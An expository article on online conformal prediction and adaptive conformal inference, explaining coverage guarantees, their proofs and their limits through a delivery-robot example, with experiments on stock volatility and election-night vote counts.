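# Online uncertainty quantification for safety-critical decisions: coverage guarantees and their limits

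## Prediction sets for data that arrive one at a time

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how wrong a prediction may be. It is online when data arrive one at a time and a system must state its uncertainty about each outcome before seeing it. Electricity forecasters, heart monitors and self-driving cars all work under this condition. Systems often express their uncertainty as a prediction set, a set of outcomes issued in advance that should contain the one that occurs. When the outcome is a number, the set is usually an interval. A set covers if it contains the outcome; otherwise the step is a miss. The user chooses a target miss rate, written α, so α = 0.1 corresponds to a target of 90% coverage. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, builds such sets around the output of any predictive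 model. Its guarantees require no knowledge of the distribution behind the data, but in their classical form they require that the order of the data carries no information.

A delivery robot on a busy pavement might predict, ten times a second, how far the pedestrian ahead will move in the next tenth of a second. It puts an interval around that distance, which marks out a region of pavement, and brakes if the region meets its own path.

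A region that is too small is dangerous, because the robot drives on across ground where the pedestrian is about to step. A region that is too large has a different cost. It meets the robot's path nearly all the time, the robot brakes for everyone in sight, and the parcels stay where they are. Coverage alone is easy to get, since a region as wide as the street never misses. The difficulty is to cover at the stated rate with regions small enough to be of use. (Whether a robot that does so is also safe is a separate and harder question.)

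### Scores, thresholds and the rank argument

At each step t of the online protocol, the robot observes the features x_t, here the pedestrian's recent positions and speed, and issues a prediction set C_t. It then learns the outcome y_t and may use it to revise its model, or the rule that determines the size of the set, before step t + 1. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, present this protocol as a game between a Predictor and a player called Reality, with a running count of the misses.

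Conformal methods turn a model's prediction into a set by means of a score, a number s(x, y) that grows as the outcome y disagrees more with the model's prediction for x. The usual choice is the absolute error. The set then contains every outcome whose score does not exceed a threshold q_t:

C_t = {y : s(x_t, y) ≤ q_t}

If the score is the absolute error, the prediction set is the model's prediction plus or minus q_t. Other scores let the width vary from case to case. For example, dividing the error by an estimate of how hard the case is to predict gives a wide interval for a running child and a narrow one for a person waiting at a bus stop. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the most important decision a practitioner makes, because the basic coverage guarantee holds for any score but the size of the sets depends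 heavily on it.

Split conformal prediction is the simplest way to find the threshold. It splits the past data into two parts, trains the model on one, and computes the score of each of the n cases in the other, called the calibration set. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these n scores, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Suppose the robot's engineers have 19 past errors in the calibration set and set α = 0.1. Then k = 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the threshold is the 18th smallest error.

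This threshold covers the next outcome with probability at least 90% if the 19 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are an example. If no two of the 20 errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 20. It is at or below the 18th smallest old error exactly when its rank among all 20 is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. For general n, the probability without ties is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1).

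The "+ 1" matters when data are scarce. With ten past errors, setting the threshold at the ninth smallest, the empirical 90% quantile, gives coverage with probability 9/11, about 82%. The conformal rule uses the tenth, which gives 10/11. With eight errors or fewer, k is larger than n, and the threshold must be infinite.

The argument holds even for a poor model, which produces large errors and therefore a large threshold and wide sets. Gammerman and Vovk compare conformal prediction with a Bayesian method in a simulation where both start from a badly wrong assumption about the size of the model's coefficients. Only about 15% of the outcomes fell inside the Bayesian 90% intervals, while the conformal intervals kept their coverage and became much wider.

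When the data are split, the calibration cases cannot be used to train the model. Full conformal prediction avoids the split. For every candidate outcome y, it adds the pair (x_t, y) to the past data, refits the model, and scores all n + 1 cases with it. It keeps y in the set if the share of cases whose scores are at least as large as the candidate's exceeds α. If y is the true outcome, the model was fitted to the new case in the same way as to the old ones, so the rank argument applies again, provided that the fitting procedure ignores the order of the data. The drawback is that the model must be refitted for every candidate, which takes a lot of computation. Shortcuts exist for some methods, such as ridge regression, but a robot with a tenth of a second to spare will usually have to split the data.

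### What the 90% averages over

The property proved above is marginal coverage, the probability of covering one new case, averaged over the calibration data and over all cases. Coverage can be much lower for a particular calibration set or group of cases. For example, if one pedestrian in nine is a child, 95% coverage for adults and 50% for children still give 90% overall. Correcting this requires methods designed for groups of cases.

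The average over calibration data is easier to overlook. Gammerman and Vovk interpret it in frequentist terms as the fraction of misses across many generated sequences, each with new past data and one new case, though they concede that this scheme is artificial. The engineers have only one calibration set, and the robot must use the threshold it yields.

The threshold varies with the calibration set, and for independent draws from one distribution, the resulting variation in coverage is known exactly. Once the calibration set is fixed, the true coverage of a split conformal set is the fraction of the score distribution at or below the threshold. The threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, so if there are no ties, this fraction behaves like the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it therefore follows a Beta(k, n +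 1 − k) distribution. With 100 calibration scores and α = 0.1, k is 91 and the distribution is Beta(91, 10), with a mean of about 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. Roughly one calibration set in eighteen gives a true coverage below 85%. This result requires more than exchangeability, because the distribution of the calibration scores has to approach the true distribution as their number grows.

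Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that this spread undermines a common case for using conformal prediction in medicine, where labelled data are scarce: that the marginal guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. When applied to many patients, the guarantee assumes a fresh calibration set before each use, but a clinic calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for every patient. In their test, a model sorted images of colon tissue into nine types. At a 90% target, 19% of the calibration sets of size 10 gave less than 85% coverage. The shortfall disappeared only when the sets reached 200 images.

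The Beta formula gives nearly the same number. With ten calibration points, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, and the probability that all ten fall in the lowest 85% of the distribution is 0.85 to the tenth power, or 0.197. The experiment therefore confirms known theory, and it matters because the effect is large at sample sizes a hospital might use.

The engineers can choose a higher threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger but raises true coverage to at least 90% for nearly every calibration set, not just on average. With 100 errors, using the 96th smallest instead of the 91st achieves this for about 98% of calibration sets. With ten errors, even the largest gives less than 90% coverage for about 35% of calibration sets, so ten are too few. A user who wants 95% confidence that coverage reaches 90% needs at least 29 errors. Kladny and colleagues consider such conditional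 guarantees informative only for very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for a few hundred cases and a 90% target, though it is right for a few dozen. They exclude from their critique methods that build in such a margin from the start.

### Vovk's result for exchangeable data

In the online protocol, the calibration set can grow with each new outcome. Conformal prediction was an online method from early on. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) present it as designed for successive predictions on an accumulating data set.

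*On-line Confidence Machines Are Well-Calibrated* (Vovk, 2002) proves the central theorem. If the data are exchangeable and full conformal prediction is run online with random tie-breaking, then misses at different steps are independent, and each has probability exactly α. This is stronger than marginal coverage, which fixes the probability of a miss at each step but allows misses to depend on one another. Even though the sets at steps 500 and 501 are computed from almost the same past data, a miss at step 500 does not make a miss at step 501 more likely.

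The proof works backwards in time. If we know the first t cases but not their order, each is equally likely to have come last, so the probability of a miss at step t is α whatever the cases are. Once we learn which case came last, the remaining t − 1 are still in random order, so the probability of a miss at step t − 1 is also α, whether or not there was a miss at step t. Repeating this argument back to the first case shows that misses at different steps are independent. The random tie-breaking makes the probability exactly α even when (1 − α)(n + 1) is not a whole number.

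If this held for the robot, which issues 600 sets a minute, an average of 60 sets would miss each minute at α = 0.1, with a standard deviation of about seven. More than 75 misses in a minute would be rare, and the probability that any three given consecutive sets all miss would be one in a thousand. Long-run coverage, the share of steps covered so far, would tend to 90% by the law of large numbers.

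The theorem also weakens the objection about small calibration sets. A robot with an unlucky fixed threshold and a true coverage of 85% will miss 15% of the time all day, but if it adds each new error to its calibration set, chance deviations in its coverage average out over time. The theorem does not guarantee a miss probability of α given everything observed so far. Although misses are independent of earlier misses, they depend on the earlier errors themselves, so somebody who knew the true distribution could tell from the first 100 errors whether the current threshold was too low.

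Gammerman and Vovk ran a conformal predictor online on 9,298 images of handwritten digits. At a target miss rate of 2.5%, about 2.5% of the prediction sets missed the correct digit, and only about 3% contained more than one digit. However, they had put the images in random order before the run.

### When order matters

When a robot predicts how pedestrians will move, its errors are not exchangeable, meaning equally likely in any order. Errors a tenth of a second apart concern the same person and tend to be similar, and the crowd changes over an afternoon.

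Suppose the robot is approaching a school as lessons end. People around it move less and less predictably, and its errors grow by 1 mm at each step, from 1 mm to 19 mm. The threshold is the 18th smallest error, 18 mm. The next error is 20 mm, a miss. The robot adds it to the calibration set, which now holds 20 errors. The threshold becomes the 19th smallest, 19 mm, and the next error is 21 mm, another miss. The misses continue for as long as the trend does. Coverage is zero, although the same numbers in random order would have given at least 90%. The first step of the rank argument fails because the newest error always ranks last instead of being equally likely to take any rank. If the errors had been shrinking, the sets would have covered every time but been needlessly wide.

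An obvious response is to give recent errors more weight. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives each past case i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and gives the new case a weight of 1. The threshold is the smallest value such that past errors at or below it carry at least a share 1 − α of the total weight, including the new case's. If the past weights are too small to reach that share, the threshold is infinite.

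The guarantee for this weighted method makes no assumption about the data, but it weakens as the data depart from exchangeability. The measure of departure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let d_i be this distance between the sequence of scores as it stands and the same sequence after case i and the new case have changed places. Then

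coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

where both sums run over the past cases. If the data are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and the weights cost no coverage. If the cases are independent, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. An old case from a very different distribution therefore does little damage as long as its weight is small.

The bound is simple when the weights shrink by a factor ρ for each step into the past. If the cases are independent and their distribution changed abruptly k steps ago but has been stable since, the loss of coverage is at most ρ^k. For ρ = 0.99, this bound is about 0.90 one second after the change, which leaves the robot with no guarantee, and it falls to 0.05 only after 30 seconds. If the distribution instead drifts by at most ε per step in total variation distance, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), or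 200ε for ρ = 0.99.

A smaller ρ tightens both bounds, but it also reduces the effective number of past errors, which tends to make the sets larger. At ρ = 0.95, the loss after an abrupt change falls below 0.05 in about six seconds. At ρ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the weights of past errors always sum to less than 9, so the new case has more than a tenth of the total weight and the robot's region is infinite at every step.

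The method does well on real data with moderate drift. Barber and colleagues predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, with a 90% coverage target and ρ = 0.99. Ordinary full conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the outcomes, while the weighted version covered 89.0% with intervals about 7% wider. When they also let the regression favour recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than those of ordinary conformal prediction. Their theory applies to such order-dependent fitting only if the method first swaps the time labels of the new case and a randomly chosen one. When they shuffled the data as a control, coverage of ordinary conformal prediction rose to 89.9%.

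Weighting would not help the robot outside the school. Each new error there is larger than every earlier one, so any finite threshold taken from past errors is too low, whatever the weights. The bound correctly gives no assurance in this case, because the distances are all 1. More generally, the engineers do not know the distances, so they cannot use the bound to calculate how much coverage they have lost. They also have to choose the weights beforehand, from a rough idea of how fast the street changes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a method for data whose distribution changes in unknown ways. The method, adaptive conformal inference, does not require that prior judgment and uses the observed misses to adjust the size of the sets.

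## Adaptive conformal inference: the right miss rate in the long run on any sequence

Outside the school, the robot aimed at a miss rate of 10% and missed every time. Usually, though, lowering the nominal miss rate lowers the actual one, even when the two differ. If a threshold meant to miss 10% of the time misses 25% of the time, one meant to miss 3% of the time may miss about 10%. Gibbs and Candès use this relationship: at each step there may be some nominal level, α_t*, whose actual miss rate equals the target α. This level is unknown and shifts as the data change, so adaptive conformal inference searches for it by trial and error.

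The search needs one adjustable number, the working level α_t, which takes the place of α in the rule for the threshold and usually starts at α. After each outcome, let err_t be 1 if the set missed and 0 if it covered. The next working level is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where the step size γ is a small positive number. A miss lowers the level by γ(1 − α), which enlarges the next set. A covered outcome raises the level by γα, which shrinks the next set. With α = 0.1, one miss cancels exactly nine covered outcomes, so the level drifts downwards if more than one outcome in ten is a miss and upwards if fewer are. Two conventions complete the method: a level below 0 gives the infinite set, and a level above 1 gives the empty set.

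Gibbs and Candès also tried replacing err_t with a weighted average of all misses so far, with weights that shrink by 5% for each step into the past. The level moved more smoothly but followed almost the same path, so they kept the simpler rule.

### Six updates outside the school

Suppose the robot keeps its 19 calibration errors, from 1 mm to 19 mm, while the new errors keep growing by 1 mm a step from 20 mm. Let γ be 0.05, so that a miss lowers the level α_t by 0.045 and a covered outcome raises it by 0.005. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration error, where k is now 20(1 − α_t), rounded up.

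| Step | Working level | Threshold | New error | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 18 mm | 20 mm | miss | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 19 mm | 21 mm | miss | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | infinite | 22 mm | covered | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | infinite | 23 mm | covered | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | infinite | 24 mm | covered | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.025 | infinite | 25 mm | covered | 0.030 |

At step 3, k is 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the region is infinite. The level then climbs to 0.050 at step 11. There k is 19 again, the region shrinks to 19 mm, and the robot misses an error of 30 mm. From then on it misses exactly once in ten steps for as long as the trend lasts. It reaches 90% coverage only because the region is infinite on the other nine steps, when the robot stands still.

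Adding the new errors to the calibration set would make little difference. Principato and Stoltz (2025), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, point out that with a fixed calibration set of n scores, the working level affects the region only through its value rounded to a multiple of 1/(n + 1). With 19 errors, the robot can choose among only 21 regions, and none of them lies between 19 mm and the largest possible.

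### Moving the threshold itself

A second version of the method does without calibration scores and adjusts the threshold directly:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η_t(err_t − α)

The signs are reversed because a higher threshold, unlike a higher working level, means a larger set. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this version quantile tracking. Its step size η_t has the units of the score, here millimetres. With a constant step size of 10 mm, a miss raises the robot's threshold by 9 mm and a covered outcome lowers it by 1 mm. The first error outside the school, 20 mm, exceeds the threshold of 18 mm, which rises to 27 mm. The region covers the next four errors, and the threshold falls to 23 mm. The sixth error, 25 mm, is a miss, and the cycle repeats with the threshold 5 mm higher. The robot now misses one step in five, twice the target, but its regions are finite and only a few millimetres too wide. The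 extra misses push the threshold up, and they end when the errors stop growing.

This rule is an instance of gradient descent, which reduces a loss by taking small steps against its slope. The loss is the pinball loss, which penalises a threshold q at different rates according to whether it lies below or above the score s:

loss(q, s) = (1 − α)(s − q) if s > q, and α(q − s) if s ≤ q

At α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 when the threshold is 1 mm too low and 0.1 when it is 1 mm too high. As a fixed threshold rises, the total loss over a long list of scores falls at rate 0.9 for every step that misses and rises at rate 0.1 for every step that covers, so it stops falling when one step in ten misses. The 90% quantile of the scores therefore minimises the total loss.

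At each step, the slope of the loss is α if the set covers the outcome and α − 1 if it misses, so it equals α − err_t in both cases. Subtracting η_t times this slope from q_t gives the update above. Gibbs and Candès derive the rule for the working level in the same way, but replace the score with the largest level at which the set would still have contained the outcome.

Theorists usually judge gradient descent by its regret, the accumulated loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, but low regret does not guarantee coverage. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives an example with a coverage target of 50%. The scores alternate between 0.5 and 1 and the thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9, so every set misses. Each threshold is only 0.1 too low, whereas the best fixed threshold is off by 0.25 on average,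 so the regret is negative even though coverage is zero.

Coverage depends instead on the average slope, which equals the target miss rate minus the actual one because the slope at each step is α − err_t. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) studies sequences whose average slope tends to zero, and shows that this property neither implies low regret nor follows from it. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) restores a connection by redefining regret, replacing each difference in loss with the slope times the difference between the two thresholds. It proves that a bound on this linearised regret also bounds the coverage error. Gibbs and Candès mention gradient descent only in passing, because a comparison with the best fixed level is not very informative about a method that follows a moving one.

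### The proof

Their own guarantee rests on the fact that the working level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The level starts between 0 and 1, and each update moves it by less than γ, so it could fall below −γ only from a level already below 0. But the level falls only after a miss, and a level below 0 gives the infinite set, which contains every outcome and cannot miss. The next update therefore raises the level. Likewise, a level above 1 gives the empty set, which always misses, so the next update lowers the level.

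Now add up the updates from step 1 to step T. Each one adds γα to the level, and each miss subtracts γ. If m_T is the number of misses, then

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − m_T)

and rearranging gives

m_T − αT = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ

The left side is the number of misses in excess of the target. The right side is the distance the level has fallen, divided by the step size, and it cannot grow without limit because the level stays in its interval. Its absolute value is at most (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/γ. Dividing by T gives the guarantee:

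|m_T/T − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT)

As T grows, the right side shrinks to zero, so long-run coverage tends to exactly 1 − α.

The robot's numbers match the identity. After 11 steps outside the school it has missed three times, which is 1.9 more than the 1.1 misses that a 10% rate would give. Its working level has fallen by 0.095, from 0.1 to 0.005, and dividing that drop by the step size of 0.05 also gives 1.9.

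The proof uses only arithmetic on a list of hits and misses, with no probability. It holds for every such list, even if the data follow a trend, jump or repeat, and even if the model is poor or changes at every step. Principato and Stoltz describe the setting as a game against a possibly malicious opponent who picks the outcomes.

The proof requires that the robot learns each outcome before the next update and that the infinite set is available. If the engineers capped the region at 19 mm, the largest error in the calibration set, the robot outside the school would miss at every step while the working level fell without limit. A cap is harmless only if no error can exceed it, for example because nobody can run that far in a tenth of a second.

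The same argument works for the threshold version if every score lies between 0 and a maximum B. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that, with a constant step size η, the threshold stays between −αη and B + (1 − α)η. The number of misses then differs from αT by at most (B + η)/η. If the robot's errors cannot exceed one metre and η is 10 mm, the difference is at most 101 misses.

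### How much the bound allows

Gibbs and Candès set γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With α = α_1 = 0.1, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. After 1,000 steps, which take the robot less than two minutes, the bound is 0.181, so the miss rate could be anything from 0 to 28%. After 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.018.

The bound of 181 is large mainly because it also covers having too few misses. For the level to rise from 0.1 to 1, the robot must make 180 fewer misses than the target, which takes at least 1,800 steps. The level can fall by at most 0.105, from 0.1 to −0.005, so the number of misses can never exceed αT by more than 0.105/0.005 = 21. The robot can therefore miss at most 121 times in the first 1,000 steps and 1,021 times in the first 10,000. This one-sided bound is far tighter, and it is the better choice when misses are a greater concern than wide sets. However, it applies only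 to counts that start at the first step. A later window that opens with the level near 1 can contain up to 201 excess misses.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could not guarantee at most 21 misses above the target. If each step misses independently with probability 10%, the number of misses in 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of 30, and it exceeds the target by more than 21 about one time in four. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that enforcing such regularity has a drawback when the data are independent draws from one distribution. They compare each method with an oracle that knows the distribution and issues sets with exactly the right coverage at every step. They measure disagreement by counting the steps at which the outcome falls in one of the two sets but not the other.

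Suppose a method must keep its miss rate within a constant multiple of T^(−β) of the target on every sequence. Gui and colleagues show that, for some distributions, its expected disagreement with the oracle then grows at least in proportion to the larger of √T and T^β. Learning an unknown distribution already causes disagreement on the order of √T, so the requirement doesn't increase the growth rate when β is at most 1/2. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size has β = 1, so it disagrees with the oracle on a fixed share of steps however long it runs. It enlarges its next sets after a chance run of misses, even though on such data it should leave the threshold alone.

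Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound itself can hardly be improved without an assumption about the starting level. They consider a simple case in which the ideal level α* never changes. The actual miss rate rises in a straight line from 0 at level 0 to α at level α*, and in another straight line to 1 at level 1. They also replace each miss with its expected value, which removes the noise. For small γ, the level then moves steadily from α_1 towards α*, and after T steps the miss rate differs from the target by

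|α_1 − α*| × (1 − (1 − cγ)^T)/(γT)

where c is the slope of the line on which the level moves, divided by nothing else: a steeper line means a faster approach. Once the level has arrived, the factor in brackets is close to 1. What remains is the general bound, except that the distance |α_1 − α*| stands where the bound has max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ. Since α* may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a guarantee for all cases has to allow for the longest possible journey. If α* is 0.02, for instance, the level must fall by 0.08, and at γ = 0.005 that takes 16 excess misses of the 21 allowed. Those misses are the only evidence the method has that it started in the wrong place.

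After this initial phase, assumptions about the data lead to stronger results. Gibbs and Candès analyse an environment that switches at random between hidden states, as a street might between calm and crowded, with a fixed score and calibration set. A miss enlarges the next sets, which makes misses negatively correlated. This alone would bring the average miss rate to its target at least as fast as if misses were independent coin tosses, but long stays in a state to which the level has not fully adapted can slow convergence.

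### Stock volatility and election night

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices, measured as the squared daily return. They forecast it with GARCH(1,1), a common model in finance that predicts the next day's variance from the latest squared return and the previous variance estimate. They refitted the model every day to the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. The score was the absolute error divided by the forecast, and they took the threshold from the scores of the previous 1,250 days. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with the level fixed at 0.1, so the fixed-level version also had an up-to-date model and recent scores.

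Gibbs and Candès tracked local coverage, the share of outcomes covered in a window of 500 trading days, and compared it with that of independent coin tosses with a 10% chance of a miss. The adaptive method's local coverage stayed within the variation expected of the coin tosses, while the fixed method's strayed far from 90%. During the 2008 financial crisis, the fixed method failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, while the adaptive method maintained its coverage. Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks and indices and showed four in the main text because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, so those plots exaggerate how often a fixed level fails. The adaptive method performed well on all 12.

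The adaptive method also has a built-in advantage when methods are compared on local coverage. By the identity in the proof, the excess misses in any window equal the fall in the working level divided by γ, so local coverage can stray far from the target only if the level moves far. With γ = 0.005 and a 90% target, a fall of 0.05 over 500 days means ten excess misses and a local coverage of 88%. In tests on electricity demand and on images, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates found that a constant step size gave steadier coverage over windows of 1,000 steps than even the best fixed threshold. They attribute this to overcorrection, in which several chance misses in a row lead the method to issue an overly wide interval, and they warn against mistaking the steadiness for better performance.

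The result on stocks depended heavily on the choice of score. When Gibbs and Candès used the absolute error without dividing it by the forecast, the adaptive method's local coverage swung much more widely around 90%. Errors grow when markets are turbulent, and dividing by the forecast removes most of that change, so the working level needs to adjust less. A larger γ partly offset the wider swings.

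The second dataset comes from the 2020 US presidential election, when *The Washington Post* used a conformal method to predict county vote totals on election night. Gibbs and Candès rebuilt the core of that method to predict Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties from the 2016 Democratic vote and data on age, sex, ethnicity, income and education. Eastern counties tend to report before western ones, so the data are not exchangeable. To imitate this reporting order, they arranged the counties by time zone, from the east coast to Hawaii, and randomly within each zone. They began predicting after 500 counties. For each new county, they fitted a model of the change in votes since 2016 to three quarters of the counties already seen and calibrated it on the rest.

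Measured over windows of 300 counties, the fixed method's coverage dropped sharply where the data moved from one time zone to the next. The adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90% throughout, with deviations about as large as coin tosses would produce. The adaptive method recovered from a few abrupt changes in this experiment, but the conditions were easier than on a real election night, when results can arrive late or in batches. Gibbs and Candès list both complications as open problems.

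They chose γ = 0.005 because the level stayed fairly stable but still followed the shifts they observed. With much smaller values, the method behaved like the fixed one. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), describes the choice of γ as a weakness of the original method because it requires knowing how fast the data-generating process changes.

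## What long-run coverage leaves open, and what no method can promise

Whatever its step size, adaptive conformal inference guarantees only that about αT of the first T prediction sets miss the true outcome. It does not guarantee how large the sets are or when the misses occur, so a robot can meet the guarantee and still be useless or dangerous.

### Everything or nothing

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) describes a method that has perfect long-run coverage but ignores the data. At each step it outputs the set of all possible outcomes with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. Only the full set covers the outcome, so the method covers each outcome with probability exactly 1 − α, on any sequence. With α = 0.1, a robot that relied on these sets would stand still on about 90% of steps and drive as if the street were empty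 on the rest.

Full and empty sets can reach the target coverage even without a coin. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* includes a baseline that issues them in a fixed cycle, to check that coverage is measured correctly. At α = 0.1, each cycle has nine full sets and one empty one, so coverage is exactly 90% at the end of every cycle. Adaptive conformal inference can't match this precision, so ranking methods by coverage error alone would put the useless baseline first. Outside the school, adaptive conformal inference settled into nearly the same cycle, with nine infinite regions followed by a miss.

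The pinball loss does detect such methods. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) considers a variant that sets the threshold to its maximum D on a share 1 − α of the steps and to 0 on the rest, in a case where every score is D/2. A fixed threshold of D/2 would have no loss. With α = 0.1, the variant loses 0.1 × D/2 on nine steps in ten and 0.9 × D/2 on the tenth, an average of 0.09D per step, so its regret grows in proportion to T. It has the right coverage despite this high regret, unlike the example from Ramalingam and colleagues, which had low regret and no coverage.

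Liang and colleagues prefer a measure closer to what a user of prediction sets wants. They take the per-step coverage, which is the probability that the set issued at step t covers, given the past data and the result of any coin toss. The gap at step t is the absolute difference between this probability and 1 − α. At α = 0.1, the full set covers with probability 1 and has a gap of 0.1, while the empty set has a gap of 0.9. The average gap of the coin method is therefore

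0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

or 2α(1 − α) in general. Its average coverage, on the other hand, has no gap at all. Liang and colleagues describe the difference as the gap of an average versus an average of gaps. The average of the gaps is always at least as large as the gap of the average, so small gaps at each step imply the right long-run rate. The converse fails because too much coverage at some steps can cancel too little at others. A robot with 100% coverage in the morning and 80% in the afternoon has 90% over the day if the two halves are equally long, and its average gap is 0.1.

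The probability is conditional on the result of the coin toss. This matters because the coin method has 90% coverage at every step before the toss, so it would satisfy a per-step guarantee that averaged over the toss. The measure also requires outcomes to be random. On a fixed sequence, each set either contains the outcome or doesn't, so its coverage is 1 or 0. At α = 0.1, every method then has a gap of at least 0.1 at every step. Liang and colleagues therefore assume independent data whose distribution may drift, and prove how slowly the sum of the gaps can grow in that case.

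### A run of misses after a calm spell

Adaptive conformal inference responds to the data but lets misses cluster. Each covered outcome raises the working level, which allows more misses later. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the level rises by 0.0005 per covered step, so 1,800 consecutive covered steps, or three minutes of the robot's time, raise it from 0.1 to 1.

If misses now begin, each one lowers the level by 0.0045, so after 222 in a row it has fallen by 0.999, to 0.001. If the calibration set is large enough for the region still to be finite, one more miss is possible, which takes the level below 0 and makes the region infinite. The robot can therefore be wrong 223 times in a row, for 22 seconds. Its miss rate over all 2,023 steps is 11%, well within the guarantee.

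No run of misses can be longer than that. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that any window contains fewer than (1 + γ(1 + α))/γ misses above the target. For these values, that bound is the earlier limit of 201. A run of m misses contains 0.9m excess misses, so m can be at most 223.

A long run of misses can occur in fairly ordinary conditions. Suppose the robot has the same 19 calibration errors as before, 1 mm to 19 mm, and waits at a crossing among people who are standing still. Its new errors are all below 1 mm, so even the smallest region covers them, and after three minutes the level is 1. When the light changes and people start to walk, the errors rise to 10 mm, the median of the calibration set. The region is too small until the level falls below 0.55, which takes 101 misses, or about ten seconds. The fixed threshold of 18 mm would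 have covered all of those steps.

The engineers can prevent this by capping the level at 0.1. A run then contains at most 23 misses. The limit of 21 excess misses since the first step still holds, because the cap only cancels increases in the level and the proof uses only the level's lower bound. However, the regions stay wide while everybody is standing still, and long-run coverage can exceed 90%. A larger step size also shortens the runs, to at most 23 misses at γ = 0.05, but it makes the region's size vary more from step to step.

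### Misses at the most dangerous steps

Long-run coverage weights every step equally. With a 90% target, the robot issues 36,000 regions in an hour and may miss 3,600 times. If someone is close enough to be hit for six minutes of that hour, which is also 3,600 steps, the robot could miss on every one of those steps, cover on all the others, and still achieve exactly 90% coverage. Raising the target to 99% would still allow 36 seconds of misses, all of which could occur while someone is that close.

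This arrangement doesn't require an adversary. A set defined by a threshold leaves out the outcomes with the largest scores, so the robot's prediction sets miss when people do something its model predicted poorly, such as running into the road after a ball. Those moments are often dangerous, though a pedestrian who suddenly turns away from the robot also produces a large error. Dividing the error by an estimate of difficulty helps only to the extent that the estimate identifies difficult cases in advance. If the engineers can specify the dangerous cases beforehand, such as all steps with a person within two metres, they can ask for 90% coverage within that group, which is a stronger requirement.

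### Why no method can promise coverage at every step

Let ν_t be the probability that the set issued at step t misses the outcome, given everything seen before that outcome. A guarantee that ν_t is at most α at every step would rule out all three problems. Gui and colleagues note that this guarantee requires assumptions about the data. Fang proves that without them, no method that issues bounded sets of real numbers can provide it.

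Fang considers any data-generating process, any step t, and any method whose set at that step is bounded with probability 1. For every ε between 0 and 1, Fang shows that there is a second process with the same distribution of past data and features x_t, but under which ν_t is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε. When ε is small, the set is almost certain to miss under this second process.

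Since the set is bounded, the proof can use a number K large enough that the set lies between −K and K with probability at least 1 − ε. In the second process, the outcome at step t comes from a normal distribution centred so far beyond K that it lands between −K and K with probability at most ε, whatever happened earlier. The method receives the same information under both processes, so it produces the same set, and the outcome falls outside it with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

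The argument has three premises: the method fixes the set before the outcome, the set is bounded, and a change can arrive at that step. Each can be dropped, but doing so has a drawback.

A method that waited for the outcome before issuing its set would always cover it, but it would no longer be predicting, and a robot using it would learn where a pedestrian had stepped only after driving there. Shortening the time between the prediction and the outcome still helps, because a person can move less far in a tenth of a second than in a full second. Better sensors can also help, but only with changes that show in the features before the outcome, which excludes Fang's second process because it leaves the features unchanged.

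A method that is allowed to issue unbounded sets can meet the guarantee, but the guarantee is then nearly worthless. If the method issues a bounded set with probability p at step t, the same construction makes it miss with a probability close to p. So p can be at most α, even if the guarantee averages over the method's own coin tosses, and the method must issue an unbounded set with probability at least 1 − α. The coin method achieves this bound, so no method can improve on it under this premise. A guarantee that takes the coin toss as given is stricter. If it may fail with probability at most δ, the set must be unbounded with probability at least 1 − δ.

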